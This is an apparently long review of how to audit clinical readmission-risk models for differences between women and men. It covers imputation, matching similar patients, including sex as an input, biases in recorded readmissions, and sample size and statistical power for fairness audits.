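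Such patterns can also change. Before the Swedish hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test, 36.5% of women and 42.5% of men had a heart ultrasound. Afterwards, 54.0% of women and 55.1% of men did. A model trained on the earlier data would have learned from a difference in testing that later almost disappeared.

Researchers often fill in missing test results with an average. Using a separate average for each sex can produce larger errors than using one average for everyone, even though it seems fairer. Suppose doctors test 20 of 100 women, mainly those they expect to have high values, and 80 of 100 men. The tested women average 30, the tested men average 15, and the untested women would have averaged 10. Filling in the women's missing results with the tested women's average makes them 20 too high on average. Using the average of everyone tested, which is 18, makes them only 8 too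 high.

Jeanselme and colleagues ran simulations with 100,000 people in one group and 1,000 in the other. Whether they filled in missing results with one overall average or a separate average for each group hardly changed the overall AUC. But when results were missing at random within the smaller group, that group's AUC was more than 0.1 higher with separate averages. No method was best in every simulation, and adding columns that mark missing results helped the smaller group in one simulation and hurt it in another. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison of women and men using several ways of filling in missing results.

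### Which women and men are alike?

A different kind of audit checks whether similar patients get similar scores. Xu, Hwang and colleagues built a tool for this called EquiLense, described in *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI* (2025, revised April 2026). They tested it on 59,047 Stanford surgical patients aged 50 or over, 52% of them women. One model predicted delirium (sudden confusion) after surgery, and another readmission within 30 days.

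EquiLense treats each patient's clinical features as a vector and, by default, counts two patients as similar if the angle between their vectors is within about 8 degrees. It then averages the absolute difference in predicted probability over all matched pairs. Xu and colleagues call this average the mean predicted probability difference.

Even two similar women rarely get identical scores, so the useful figure is the average difference between a woman and a man minus the average difference between two women. For delirium, this was 2.7 percentage points. The corresponding figure for Asian patients compared with White patients was 4.5 points.

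The measure averages the size of the score differences without showing whether women or men score higher. Suppose a woman scores 15 points above a similar man in one pair and 30 points below in another. The measure would be 22.5 points, although women score 7.5 points lower on average. Xu and colleagues also trained the models with SMOTE, which can inflate predicted risks, so 2.7 points may not correspond to 2.7 points of actual risk.

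The article does not report readmission results separately for women and men, and its readmission model would be a poor basis for comparing missed cases. The model had an AUC of 0.61 and a sensitivity of 2%, correctly flagging about 20 of about 1,040 readmissions in the test set. Its accuracy was 91%, the same as for a model that flags nobody.

The result also depends on which features are used to match patients. In a separate check, Xu and colleagues matched patients on age, weight for height and an index of chronic illness, and then on all clinical features. Differences between matched patients were smaller with all the features. We would expect this even from an unfair model, because patients with the same inputs get the same score. With only three variables, a patient with a broken hip can match one who had a hernia repaired, and their scores should differ.

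Using everything in the record creates the opposite problem: few patients match on every feature. If two patients have a 90% chance of agreeing on any one feature, and the features are independent, their chance of agreeing on every feature is 73% with three features, 12% with 20, and about 1 in 38,000 with 100.

Accepting near matches doesn't solve this when most codes are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 codes and each patient has a 1% chance of having each one. Two random patients agree on about 980 codes, almost all of which neither has, so a count of agreements makes them 98% alike. Their cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between their code vectors, is only about 1%, because they share almost no illnesses. Depending on the formula, an auditor could conclude that nearly all patients are similar or that almost none are.

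Some patients have no counterpart of the other sex. In the Stanford data, 16.7% of patients had their womb, ovaries or prostate removed. A strict match on type of surgery excludes them from any comparison between women and men, so the audit can't detect a model that performs badly for them.

### Do more features narrow the gap?

Better predictions should shrink a gap that comes from different readmission rates. At the Dutch readmission rates and a threshold of 11%, the bell-curve formula projects these FNR gaps:

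| AUC | FNR gap |
|---|---|
| 0.63 | +20 points |
| 0.70 | +12 points |
| 0.80 | +7 points |

More features don't guarantee a higher AUC, as the Omani study and the intensive-care audit by Yang and colleagues showed. Adding neighbourhood data did, however, make the intensive-care models fairer for some subgroups. The Stanford readmission model studied by Pfohl and colleagues used half a million columns of data, yet its AUC was 0.66 for Black patients and 0.77 for Hispanic patients. Chance may explain part of that difference, since the test set had only about 45 readmissions of Black patients.

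Extra features can also widen a gap. Without features that reveal sex, a model can miss the same share of readmissions among women and men even if women return less often. When added features reveal sex, the model predicts lower average risk for women, so it flags fewer of them and misses more of those who return. More features probably narrow the gap when they clearly improve the AUC and widen it when they mainly reveal sex.

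### Should the model include sex?

Removing sex as an input has had little effect on accuracy. When Xu and colleagues removed it from the delirium model, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.77, and the change for readmission was negligible. *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (2021) reports that removing sex from a model of length of stay changed the AUC by about 0.001. Gladding and colleagues found almost no difference between heart-failure models with and without age, sex and ethnicity.

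Xu and colleagues report that removing race reduced the differences between most groups of similar patients, but they give no such figure for removing sex. A reduction would be weak evidence of fairness, because a model that doesn't use sex must give the same score to a woman and a man whose other inputs are identical, even if their real risks differ. Xu and colleagues accept that their measure can't distinguish bias from a medically justified difference.

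The best argument for keeping sex as a model input is that the same recorded value can mean different things in women and men. According to *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin*, the upper limit of normal troponin can be twice as high in men. A result between the two limits is a warning sign in a woman but normal in a man. A model that can't take sex into account gives both results the same weight.

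Keeping sex as an input also helps calibration. A model with no clues to patients' sex overestimates women's risk if women are readmitted less often than men. A hospital most concerned about missing women who will be readmitted might accept that error, because the model would miss fewer of them. Openly lowering the threshold for women would have a similar effect without distorting the scores.

Some evidence supports going further and training separate models for women and men. *A supervised machine learning approach with feature selection for sex-specific biomarker prediction* (Meyer, Mulder and Wallace, 2025) reports the best results from sex-specific models and the worst from models trained on combined data that left out sex. But those models predicted measurements such as waist size and blood pressure, and separate readmission models in the Netherlands increased the gaps in error rates.

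*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, a review, points out that a sex column probably captures the effects of gender as well as biology, which is the case against including it. If women return less often because they find it harder to get a hospital bed, a model with a sex column will give them lower scores for that reason. Deleting the column wouldn't prevent this, since other features reveal sex.

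Deleting sex from the inputs could also cause the federally required search for tools that use sex as an input to miss a model that still scores patients partly by sex. A hospital would do better to fit the model with and without sex and compare calibration and missed cases for women and men at its own threshold. Either way, it needs to keep sex in the audit data.

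## Is a recorded readmission an equally good measure for women and men?

A recorded readmission is probably not an equally good measure for women and men, although most of the differences researchers have measured are small. A return to hospital enters an auditor's data only if the patient lives long enough to return, seeks care, and is admitted as an inpatient to a hospital whose records the auditor holds. The admission must also count as unplanned under the rules. Women and men can drop out at different rates at each of these points. Childbirth stays can also create a gap on their own, because they add many low-risk patients to the women's group.

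An audit assumes that recorded readmissions are correct, and so does the explanation that most gaps between women and men come from women's lower readmission rates. If the records miss a larger share of women's returns to hospital than of men's, a gap caused by those unrecorded returns can be wrongly attributed to women's lower rates.

### Returns to another hospital

A hospital that uses only its own records misses readmissions to other hospitals. In *Data-driven insights into interhospital care fragmentation*, Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2025) examined 963,320 unplanned 30-day readmissions of people aged 65 and over in Ontario, Canada. Of the men who were readmitted, 37.9% went to a different hospital, compared with 34.5% of the women. Men's odds of going to a different hospital were still 14% higher after adjustment for age, illness, distance and other factors.

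If 10% of women and 12% of men return, and the discharging hospital sees the Ontario shares of those returns, it would record rates of 6.6% and 7.5%, shrinking the difference from 2 percentage points to 0.9. If the recorded returns are a fair sample of all returns, the FNR would stay the same, but the PPV would fall because every flagged patient who returned to another hospital would count as a false alarm. For a model that catches 40% of returns and wrongly flags 20% of other patients, the PPV would fall from 18% to 12% for women and from 21% to 13% for men.

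But the missing patients in Ontario were not typical. The frailest patients were less likely to go to another hospital, and patients who had been in intensive or other special care were more likely to. A model would probably flag many patients in both groups, so it is hard to say whether an audit based on one hospital would understate or overstate the FNR.

The audits on MIMIC-IV have this problem because the dataset covers a single Boston hospital. The readmission rate estimated from Adisa's audit was 1.04 times as high for women as for men. In Ontario, 65.5% of women's returns and 62.1% of men's were to the discharging hospital, a ratio of 1.05. A similar difference in Boston would be enough to explain women's higher rate.

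The Ontario figures may not apply elsewhere. Ghazalbash and colleagues cite earlier research in which 20% to 30% of unplanned readmissions were to a different hospital. They also report that this share rose from 36% in 2005 to 46% in 2017 in their own data, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 36% for the whole period.

### Observation stays

US hospitals can keep a patient in a bed "under observation", which Medicare pays for as outpatient care. The patient may be on an ordinary ward and get the same treatment as an inpatient. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* explains that Medicare's penalty programme counts a return only if the hospital bills both stays as inpatient. If a woman goes home after pneumonia and spends two nights under observation a week later, the programme does not count her return as a readmission.

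Women seem a little more likely than men to be placed under observation rather than admitted. *Outcomes associated with observation versus short-stay admission among chest pain patients* covers 114,043 stays at US veterans' hospitals. Women accounted for 7.0% of the observation stays and 6.4% of the short inpatient stays, so their odds of observation were about 10% higher than men's. Women also made up 63% of the 154,736 observation patients in *Who Has an Unsuccessful Observation Care Stay?*, but that figure means little without the share of women among comparable inpatients.

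A difference of that size would hardly affect an audit. If 12% of both sexes returned, and hospitals put 10% of the returning men and 11% of the returning women under observation, the recorded rates would be 10.8% for men and 10.7% for women. The rule also removes *first* stays under observation from the cohort, which has the opposite effect. Among the veterans, observation patients had 12% lower odds of readmission than short-stay inpatients, so leaving them out removes slightly more low-risk women than men.

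### Death before readmission

Statisticians call death a competing event because it prevents readmission. Many datasets record a patient who dies at home five days after discharge as not readmitted. If the model had flagged him, the audit counts a false alarm, even though he was the kind of patient who needed help.

Men die more often than women after some hospital stays. In *Sex differences in post-operative outcomes following non-cardiac surgery*, 0.3% of women and 0.4% of men died within 30 days, while 6.2% of women and 7.8% of men returned to hospital. If every patient who died would otherwise have returned, the readmission rates would be about 6.5% and 8.2%. Deaths therefore have very little effect on the measured difference in readmission between women and men after this kind of surgery.

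Deaths have much effect on 30-day readmission rates only when the death rate is high. In a hypothetical group of very ill patients, 0.8% of both the women and the men who are still alive and at home return to the hospital each day. Each day, 0.1% of the women and 0.3% of the men die.

| Within 30 days | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Died before returning | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Returned | 21.0% | 20.4% |
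| Would have returned if nobody had died | 21.3% | 21.3% |

Three times as many men as women die, but the recorded readmission rates differ by only 0.6 points. The last row shows the figures an auditor would get from a standard survival method that treats patients who die as if they had left the study. Those figures are right for comparing how readily surviving women and men return, but they overstate how many patients will come back.

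An auditor can check how much deaths affect the results by counting the flagged and unflagged patients of each sex who died. Combining death and readmission into one outcome counts these patients in the FNR, but it mixes two events that a home visit may not prevent equally well.

### Planned and unplanned returns

Planned returns are common enough that the rules for separating them from unplanned ones matter. *Prevalence, Reasons, and Predisposing Factors Associated with 30-day Hospital Readmissions in Poland* classed 26.5% of readmissions as planned and related to the first stay, and 63.9% as unplanned and related to it.

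There seems to be no direct test of whether such rules classify women's and men's returns differently, but differences in treatment give a reason to suspect that they do. For example, a man and a woman might both have a narrowed heart artery. His doctor schedules a stent for two weeks after discharge, while hers sends her home with tablets. The rules class his return for the stent as planned, so it doesn't count as a readmission. If she comes back with chest pain, that does count. If this were common, it would raise women's recorded readmission rate relative to men's. A hospital can look for this problem by counting how many women's and men's returns its rules exclude.

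### Childbirth stays

Including childbirth admissions can produce a difference between women and men even if the model treats all other patients identically. Suppose that of 1,000 women, 200 are in hospital to give birth and 800 are there for other reasons. If 2% of the first group and 12% of the second return within 30 days, that is 4 and 96 women, or 10% overall. If men also return at a rate of 12%, the difference between 10% and 12% comes entirely from the deliveries.

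Suppose that, among the men and the 800 other women, the model correctly flags half of those who return and wrongly flags a quarter of those who stay well. It gives every woman who gave birth a low score and flags none of them.

| | All women | Women without deliveries | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission rate | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| FPR | 19.6% | 25% | 25% |
| FNR | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| PPV | 21.4% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
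| Accuracy | 77.2% | 72% | 72% |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The number of false alarms among women is 176 with or without the deliveries. The FPR falls because the 196 women who gave birth and did not return join the patients who could have had a false alarm, raising the total from 704 to 900. An auditor would find a gap of 5.4 points in women's favour, and would also find that the model ranks women better. Neither result would be any use to a 74-year-old woman with heart failure. (The AUCs assume that scores follow bell curves, and that women who gave birth all score below everyone else.)

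The false negative rate rises by 2 points because the model misses all 4 returns after childbirth. If a hospital's nurses don't follow up with maternity patients, those 4 women don't belong in the audit. If the nurses do, missing all 4 is more serious than it looks from a 2-point rise.

Whether deliveries appear in the data depends on the definition:

- The Medicare penalty programme doesn't cover childbirth.
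- Medicare's hospital-wide measure sorts stays into medicine, surgery or gynaecology, cardiorespiratory, cardiovascular and neurology. It has no obstetric group.
- The Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project (HCUP), a US government collection of hospital databases, counts any inpatient admission as an index admission.

Wang and colleagues used the HCUP definition, so their audit includes childbirth stays. These stays may have lowered the readmission rate in Maryland for patients who were neither White nor Black. The published rates imply that this group's rate was about 7.7%, well below the state's average. These patients were the youngest group, with an average age of 47, and women accounted for 68% of their discharges. Both facts are consistent with many childbirth stays, though youth alone would also lower the rate.

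A delivery can be the readmission as well as the first stay. A pregnant woman might spend two nights in hospital with high blood pressure, go home, and return three weeks later to give birth. If the rules class the birth as unplanned, women's recorded readmission rate rises because of a return that no discharge nurse could or should prevent.

The simplest safeguard is to report the comparison with and without obstetric stays. The 2-point difference in the example is close to the 2.4 points in the Dutch audit. Before attributing a gap to base rates, an auditor should check how much of the difference in base rates comes from obstetric stays.

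### Do women return less often?

Whether women or men return to the hospital more often depends on the patients studied. Women returned less often than men after non-cardiac surgery, but the Polish study found higher odds of readmission for women after adjusting for age, illness, length of stay and distance from the hospital.

Evidence is divided on whether women with heart failure are readmitted more often than men. *The Female Sex Confers Different Prognosis in Heart Failure* found similar mortality in women and men, but women's adjusted probability of readmission was 1.37 times men's. A scoping review, *Readmission rates following heart failure*, lists 18 studies with no sex difference in readmission. The studies in that review differ considerably in how long they followed patients and which admissions they counted, which may explain some of the disagreement.

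A hospital therefore can't assume that its female patients are at lower risk because women in another cohort were. It also can't conclude from a lower recorded readmission rate that women are healthier without knowing how they were treated.

### Differences in treatment

*Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on treatment. It reviews 41 papers published from 2018 to 2023, 26 of them from the United States. Of the 38 that were purely retrospective reviews of patient records, 33 found a statistically significant difference between women's and men's treatment. Among the 29 that adjusted for other factors, 25 found one.

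The review's count includes differences in either direction. Women with dementia, for example, were more likely than men to get medication for it. *Women less likely to receive surgery or painkillers than men, study finds* (2026), a news story about the review, instead reported the count as 33 studies in which women were less likely to get active treatment. Still, most of the differences in invasive treatment do disadvantage women.

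The review's odds ratios are hard to picture, so the last column of the table converts some of them into the share of women who would get a treatment if half of comparable men did.

| Treatment | Odds ratio, women against men | Women treated if 50% of men are |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray examination of the heart's arteries | 0.66 | 40% |
| Opening a narrowed heart artery | 0.60 | 38% |
| Statins, in one study | 0.68 | 40% |
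| Liver transplant, in one study | 0.78 | 44% |
| Opioids from ambulance crews | 0.90 | 47% |
| Dementia medication | 1.71 | 63% |

Veenhuizen and O'Malley say that patients' preferences, barriers to access or clinical reasons could explain some of these differences, so the differences don't prove that women received worse care. In the study of Parkinson's disease, women had about half the odds of referral for deep brain stimulation, which uses an implant to ease symptoms, but once referred they were about as likely as men to go ahead. Among patients who didn't have the operation, women were more likely than men to have turned it down.

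The review probably overstates how common differences are, because its search used terms such as "sexism", "gender bias" and "sex disparities", which researchers who find no difference are less likely to use in a paper. Its tables also contradict each other at least once. In one, women with liver disease get more ablation (destroying a tumour with heat or a similar method) and less surgical removal, while another shows the reverse.

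The main concern for a readmission audit is that treatment affects both patients' risk of returning and whether a return is recorded as a readmission. If women leave hospital with less effective treatment, more of them may return, and higher risk scores for them would be correct. If doctors are also slower to admit returning women than men with the same symptoms, some of the women's returns never become readmissions. Both effects would leave women worse off, but they could cancel out in the recorded readmission rate.

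### Patients who needed care but did not come

An illness does not appear in hospital records if the person stays at home. Wang and colleagues suspected that delayed care caused part of the gaps by race and income, but this has not been tested, and the evidence for women is indirect. One Swedish study in the St Andrews review found that women waited longer than men between the first symptoms of a heart attack and a diagnostic heart tracing. In Chile, women waited significantly longer than men for treatment of five of 16 conditions, men waited longer for two, and there was no clear difference for the other nine. The review left out studies that only described barriers to access, so it provides little evidence about people who never reached a doctor.

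Even a modest loss of this kind could have a large effect on an audit. Suppose 12% of women and 12% of men need to return to hospital. All of these men return, but one in ten of these women stays at home, so the recorded rates are 12% for men and 10.8% for women. A model trained on these records will tend to give women lower scores, and it will still look well calibrated when checked against the same records.

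With an AUC of 0.63, as in the Dutch audit, and a threshold of 11.4%, the bell-curve formula used for the earlier audits gives an FNR of 46% for women and 36% for men. Women and men needed hospital care equally often, but the auditor would see that women's recorded rate was lower and conclude that base rates explained the whole 10-point gap. The 12 women in every 1,000 who stayed at home would not count as missed cases, and any whom the model had flagged would count as false alarms.

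Hospital records alone can't show whether a recorded readmission is an equally good measure for women and men. A hospital could phone a random sample of both 30 days after discharge and ask whether they had been ill, sought care or gone elsewhere for it. Death registers and insurance claims would supply some of the other missing data, but neither identifies people who needed readmission and didn't seek it.

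### What past discharge decisions hide

Even a complete record of readmissions shows only what happened under the decisions doctors made. Suppose a hospital has always sent women home three days after a certain operation and men after five. Its data contain readmission rates only for women who stayed three days and men who stayed five. If two more days would have cut the women's risk from 12% to 7%, the data would not show it. A model can predict recorded readmissions accurately for both groups and pass an audit, yet contain no information about whether the women went home too soon.

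Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It gets worse if the hospital uses the model to decide on discharges and then retrains it on the results. If the model underestimates how much one group benefits from a longer stay, the hospital discharges that group early, and the next round of data again has no long stays for that group.

*Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (Liu, Schechtman and colleagues, 2026) examines how a hospital could escape this cycle. It models a ward where patients arrive at random and stay for up to eight days, and where a longer stay lowers each patient's risk of readmission. The hospital incurs penalties for readmissions and for crowding. Under a "discharge-up-to" policy, it sets a target each day for the number of patients who remain, then discharges those who would gain least from staying until it reaches the target.

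This policy sends some patients home earlier on busy days and lets similar patients stay longer on quiet days. Over time the hospital sees what happens to every type of patient after every length of stay. Liu and colleagues proved that repeated retraining then recovers the true risks, even if the starting model is biased, provided the model's equations have the right form. The result requires random arrivals, because if the same number of patients came every day, one group could always go home after the same number of days, and the hospital would never learn what a longer stay would do for them.

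A simulation based on one Indiana hospital's records from 2010 to 2017 tested the idea over 50 rounds of retraining. It compared the idea with two policies that discharge patients by predicted risk, one with a fixed cutoff and one that accounts for crowding. The learning error is the typical distance between predicted and true risk, and the group gap is the difference in that error between White and African-American patients.

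| Discharge policy | Learning error | Group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge-up-to | 9.5 points | 1.13 points |
| Fixed risk cutoff | 12.1 points | 1.10 points |
| Risk cutoff adjusted for crowding | 12.3 points | 1.14 points |

Liu and colleagues report that their policy cut the learning error by 24% to 25%. The reduction calculated from their printed errors is 22% to 23%, and another passage in the paper gives 32%. All of these figures show an improvement, but the gap between the groups did not shrink. In their discussion, they nevertheless include smaller disparities in prediction error among the benefits.

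The paper also reports that the disparity in readmission costs fell by 38% to 63%, after subtracting the risk that each patient would have had after the longest stay. That reduction favoured White patients. African-American patients' unadjusted readmission costs were similar under all the policies.

The simulation did not compare women with men, and the hospital data left out obstetric and gynaecology patients, planned readmissions, patients who died and anyone admitted in the previous year. The researchers created the bias themselves by changing the starting model to underestimate African-American patients' risk and the benefit of keeping them in hospital longer. The method could in principle correct a bias against women, since the proof applies to any type of patient, but nobody can tell from these results how large the improvement would be.

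The result also depends on complete records. In the simulation, the model learns from every readmission. In a real hospital, retraining would bring the predictions closer to the *recorded* risk. If women who needed to return stayed at home more often than men with the same illness, the model would underestimate the women's need, and more varied lengths of stay would not correct this.

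## How many readmissions does an audit need before a gap means anything?

An audit estimates the false negative rate (FNR) from readmitted patients alone, so the estimate can be imprecise even in a large cohort if few patients are readmitted. When a model misses about 40% of readmissions, an audit with 200 readmissions for each sex can reliably detect only gaps above about 14 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 1,500 readmissions for each sex. If 11% of patients are readmitted, the audit needs about 13,700 women and 13,700 men.

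### Standard error and power

Suppose R women and S men come back, and the model misses a share F of the women and G of the men. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves the measured gap:

standard error = √(F(1 − F)/R + G(1 − G)/S)

Patients who aren't readmitted don't appear in the formula. With 200 readmissions of each sex and an FNR of 40%, each term is 0.24/200, and the standard error of the gap is 4.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.6 points, either way.

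An audit would still miss a real gap of 9.6 points half the time, because half of all audits would measure a smaller gap by chance. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, known as 80% power. That requires a real gap of 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which is 13.7 points here.

| Readmissions of each sex | Patients of each sex, if 11% return | 95% interval | Smallest gap detected with 80% power |
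|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 455 | ±19 points | 27 points |
| 200 | 1,800 | ±10 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 4,500 | ±6 points | 9 points |
| 1,500 | 13,700 | ±3.5 points | 5 points |

False alarms are much easier to compare than missed cases. In a sample of 1,800 patients of each sex, about 1,600 of each did not return, so with a false positive rate (FPR) near 20%, the smallest gap an audit can reliably detect is 4 points. An audit can therefore find a clear gap in false alarms but not in missed cases just because it has eight times as much data on false alarms.

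*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives sample size formulas for several error rates. The formulas also allow for a tolerance, the largest gap the auditor is willing to accept, which can sharply raise the number of readmissions needed. If the tolerance is 10 points and the true gap is 12, the audit has to detect the 2-point difference, which takes about 9,400 readmissions of each sex.

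### Two published gaps

Adisa found a false negative rate 0.6 percentage points lower for women than for men at a Boston hospital. If both sexes were readmitted at the average rate of 18.06%, the test set had about 6,100 readmissions of women and 5,200 of men. The standard error of the gap would then be 0.9 points, giving a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 points either side of the estimate. An audit of this size would probably have detected a gap of 2.6 points, so the fact that it didn't find one is evidence that any gap is small.

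The same audit is much less precise for smaller groups. Its largest FNR gap by race is 3.4 points, between Asian patients and those recorded as "other" or unknown. Under the same assumption about readmission rates, the interval around that gap extends about 6 points either way.

Among US veterans, Davis and colleagues found an FNR 13.8 points higher for women than for men. The test set had roughly 175 readmissions of women and 3,000 of men, which gives a standard error of 3.8 points and an interval from 6 to 21 points, close to their published interval of 7 to 22. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the reported figure.

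Women account for 95% of the squared standard error in that audit. Adding more men, however many, would lower the smallest detectable gap only from 10.8 to 10.5 points. Singh and colleagues' formula for dividing a sample implies that 56% of the audited operations should have been on women. With that mix, about 7,800 operations would have matched the precision that Davis and colleagues got from 34,000.

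### Why the 80% rule ignores chance

The 80% rule applies the same limits at every sample size. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that a fixed limit treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000.

Suppose a model misses 40% of readmissions in both sexes, and an audit flags a gap whenever the ratio of the two measured false negative rates falls outside 0.8 to 1.25. With 50 readmissions per sex, the audit will flag a gap about one time in three, even though none exists. With 200 per sex, this happens about 7% of the time. The rule can also fail to flag a gap that is almost certainly real. If a model misses 45% of 1,500 readmissions among women and 37% of 1,500 among men, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4.5 to 11.5 percentage points, but the ratio is 1.22, which is within the rule's limits.

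The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* reports on four models that predicted readmission after bowel cancer surgery in 112,077 patients. FNR and FPR differed significantly between racial groups in every model. The models still passed the 80% rule for Black and White patients and failed it only for a mixed "other" group with less than 6% of the patients, partly because the researchers applied the rule to favourable predictions, not to errors.

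*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that the rule is not an appropriate test statistic even in employment law, and recommends tests such as chi-squared, which account for the number of people. Ferrara and colleagues offer one test for large groups and another for small ones, and calculate when a group is too small for any test. If a hospital flags 10% of its patients, even a group with no flagged patients needs at least 35 members for the gap to be statistically significant.

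Auditors can keep a fixed limit on the gap if they check whether the interval around the gap includes that limit. Zhang and Chu used a limit of 5 points and repeated their audits after changing how the computer did its arithmetic. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the interval included 5 points, and in none of the 43 where it didn't.

### Bootstrap intervals

Many auditors get their intervals from the bootstrap instead of a formula. The software draws a new test set at random from the real one, returning each patient to the pool after a draw, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the gap, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

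The bootstrap only resamples the patients in the data, so it can miss uncertainty when a group is small. If ten women returned and the model flagged all ten, every resample has an FNR of 0%, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, a formula for proportions, runs from 0% to 28% for the same ten women. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, uses the Wilson formula for sensitivity (100% minus the FNR).

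Ignoring the sign of a gap also makes it larger on average. When two groups have the same true error rate, chance pushes the measured gap above zero in some audits and below zero in others. These errors cancel on average if the audit keeps the sign, but without it they all count as positive gaps. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, calculate that two groups of 500 and 2,000 with identical error rates of 50% will show an average gap of 2 percentage points. With 200 readmissions of each sex and an FNR of 40% for both, the average would be 4 points. Averaging over ten reporting periods makes the estimate steadier but does not remove this excess.

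The choice of bootstrap interval also matters when auditors ignore the gap's sign. Suppose the measured gap is 5 points and the middle 95% of gaps in the new samples runs from 1 to 12. The "percentile" interval is 1 to 12, while the "basic" interval flips that range around the estimate, giving −2 to 9. Ceross and Zhu compared the two in 2,000 simulated audits of whether updating a model had changed its gap. Switching from percentile to basic intervals raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 and wrong ones from 3 to 43. The other audits were inconclusive. Of the 43 wrong conclusions, 13 were that the gap had shrunk when it hadn't.

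### Repeated stays

Both the formula and the ordinary bootstrap treat each stay as a separate piece of evidence. But four readmissions of the same woman are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, since a model that misses one will probably miss the others. Resampling patients instead of stays, and keeping each patient's stays together, accounts for this. *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of clinical language models, resamples whole clusters and labels an interval as approximate if it is based on about 12 clusters or fewer.

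In Zhang and Chu's diabetes data, the sensitivities by race are based on as few as 43 and 31 readmitted stays, from 38 and 24 patients. If the model treats all of a patient's stays alike, counting stays instead of patients makes the standard error for the smaller group at least 14% too low. Davis and colleagues' data for 2013 cover 172,345 operations on 136,808 patients, and their article doesn't specify whether the bootstrap sampled operations or patients.

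Zhang and Chu report error rates for any group with at least 100 stays in the test data, including at least 30 that led to a readmission and at least 30 that did not. The minimum of 30 readmissions is low, because with 30 readmissions in each of two groups and an FNR of 40%, an audit can reliably detect only gaps of about 35 percentage points or more.

### Testing many groups

An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false finding, has a 64% chance of at least one false finding. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each P value must be below 0.0025. At that threshold, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 2,900 readmissions in each group instead of 1,500.

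The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false findings among the gaps an auditor reports. The auditor ranks the P values from lowest to highest and compares each with a limit, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the highest P value that is within its limit and reports that gap and every gap with a smaller P value. For five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the P values are 0.003, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the auditor reports the first three gaps, but would report only the first under Bonferroni.

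Davis and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons because their study was exploratory. Their tables of initial gaps contain 54 intervals, covering nine measures, three outcomes, and both race and sex. The sex gap in missed readmissions has a P value of about 0.0003 by the formula above, so it remains significant even after a Bonferroni correction. The sex gap in missed pneumonia is larger, at 17.9 points, but its P value is about 0.03, which is not significant after the same correction.

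Overlapping groups, such as older women and older Black women, need other methods. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) searched every combination of race, sex and age in the COMPAS data while limiting false findings. It traced the high false positive rate among Black defendants mainly to the younger ones. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presents another method, which kept false flags below 5% in simulations.

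### One simulated gap, tested repeatedly

Alu and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients, making men less likely to be readmitted, and tested two models on 300 of them. The regression's sensitivity was 71% for women and 45% for men. Those rates are consistent with it identifying 36 of 51 readmitted women and 27 of 60 readmitted men. With those counts, the 25.6-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 43 points.

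They also ran a permutation test, shuffling the sex labels 1,000 times and recalculating the gap. The P value of 0.008 means that 7 shuffles gave a gap at least as large as the observed one. A gap is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain. When they divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, the average gap was 22.6 points, with an interval from 3 to 42.

For the second model, a random forest, the gap is 7.5 points in one table and 5.5 in another, a discrepancy that amounts to one woman. The five-part test gave a gap of 13.3 points, with an interval from −4 to 31. Alu and colleagues conclude that the forest is less biased than the regression because its gap was smaller and not statistically significant. But the two models' intervals overlap almost completely, and finding a significant gap in one model but not the other doesn't establish that the models differ.

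They then repeated the experiment with the regression, changing the size of the built-in effect of being male.

| True effect | Effect the model learned | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.44 | +15.8 points |
| −0.20 | −0.60 | +35.2 points |
| −0.30 | −0.73 | +25.6 points |
| −0.50 | −0.78 | +20.0 points |
| −0.80 | −1.22 | +29.8 points |

Alu and colleagues attribute the uneven pattern to the threshold. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the standard error is about 9 points and the five gaps vary around their average by less than that. An auditor couldn't use the sensitivity gap to tell a weak effect from one eight times as strong, although the effect the model learned grew steadily with the true effect.

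The model also overestimated the effect by a similar amount every time, from 0.28 to 0.43. Five independent datasets would rarely all produce such large overestimates, so these five probably shared many of their random draws. Alu and colleagues did not run the obvious check of setting the effect to zero. With the same overestimation, the audit might have reported a bias that did not exist.

### Testing an audit procedure on 16 tasks

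Roy and colleagues tested KAISEN, their proposed audit procedure, on a much larger simulation. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 tasks, including 30-day readmission, and repeated this with three random seeds. They compared patients by sex, race, age and 12 social factors such as income and insurance, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

For each comparison, Roy and colleagues calculated the smallest detectable gap from the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group. For sex, that group had 149 such patients, which made the smallest detectable gap 15 points. The measured gap averaged 3.4 points and was not significant in any of the 16 tasks. They had not built in a sex gap, and chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4 points between two groups of 149.

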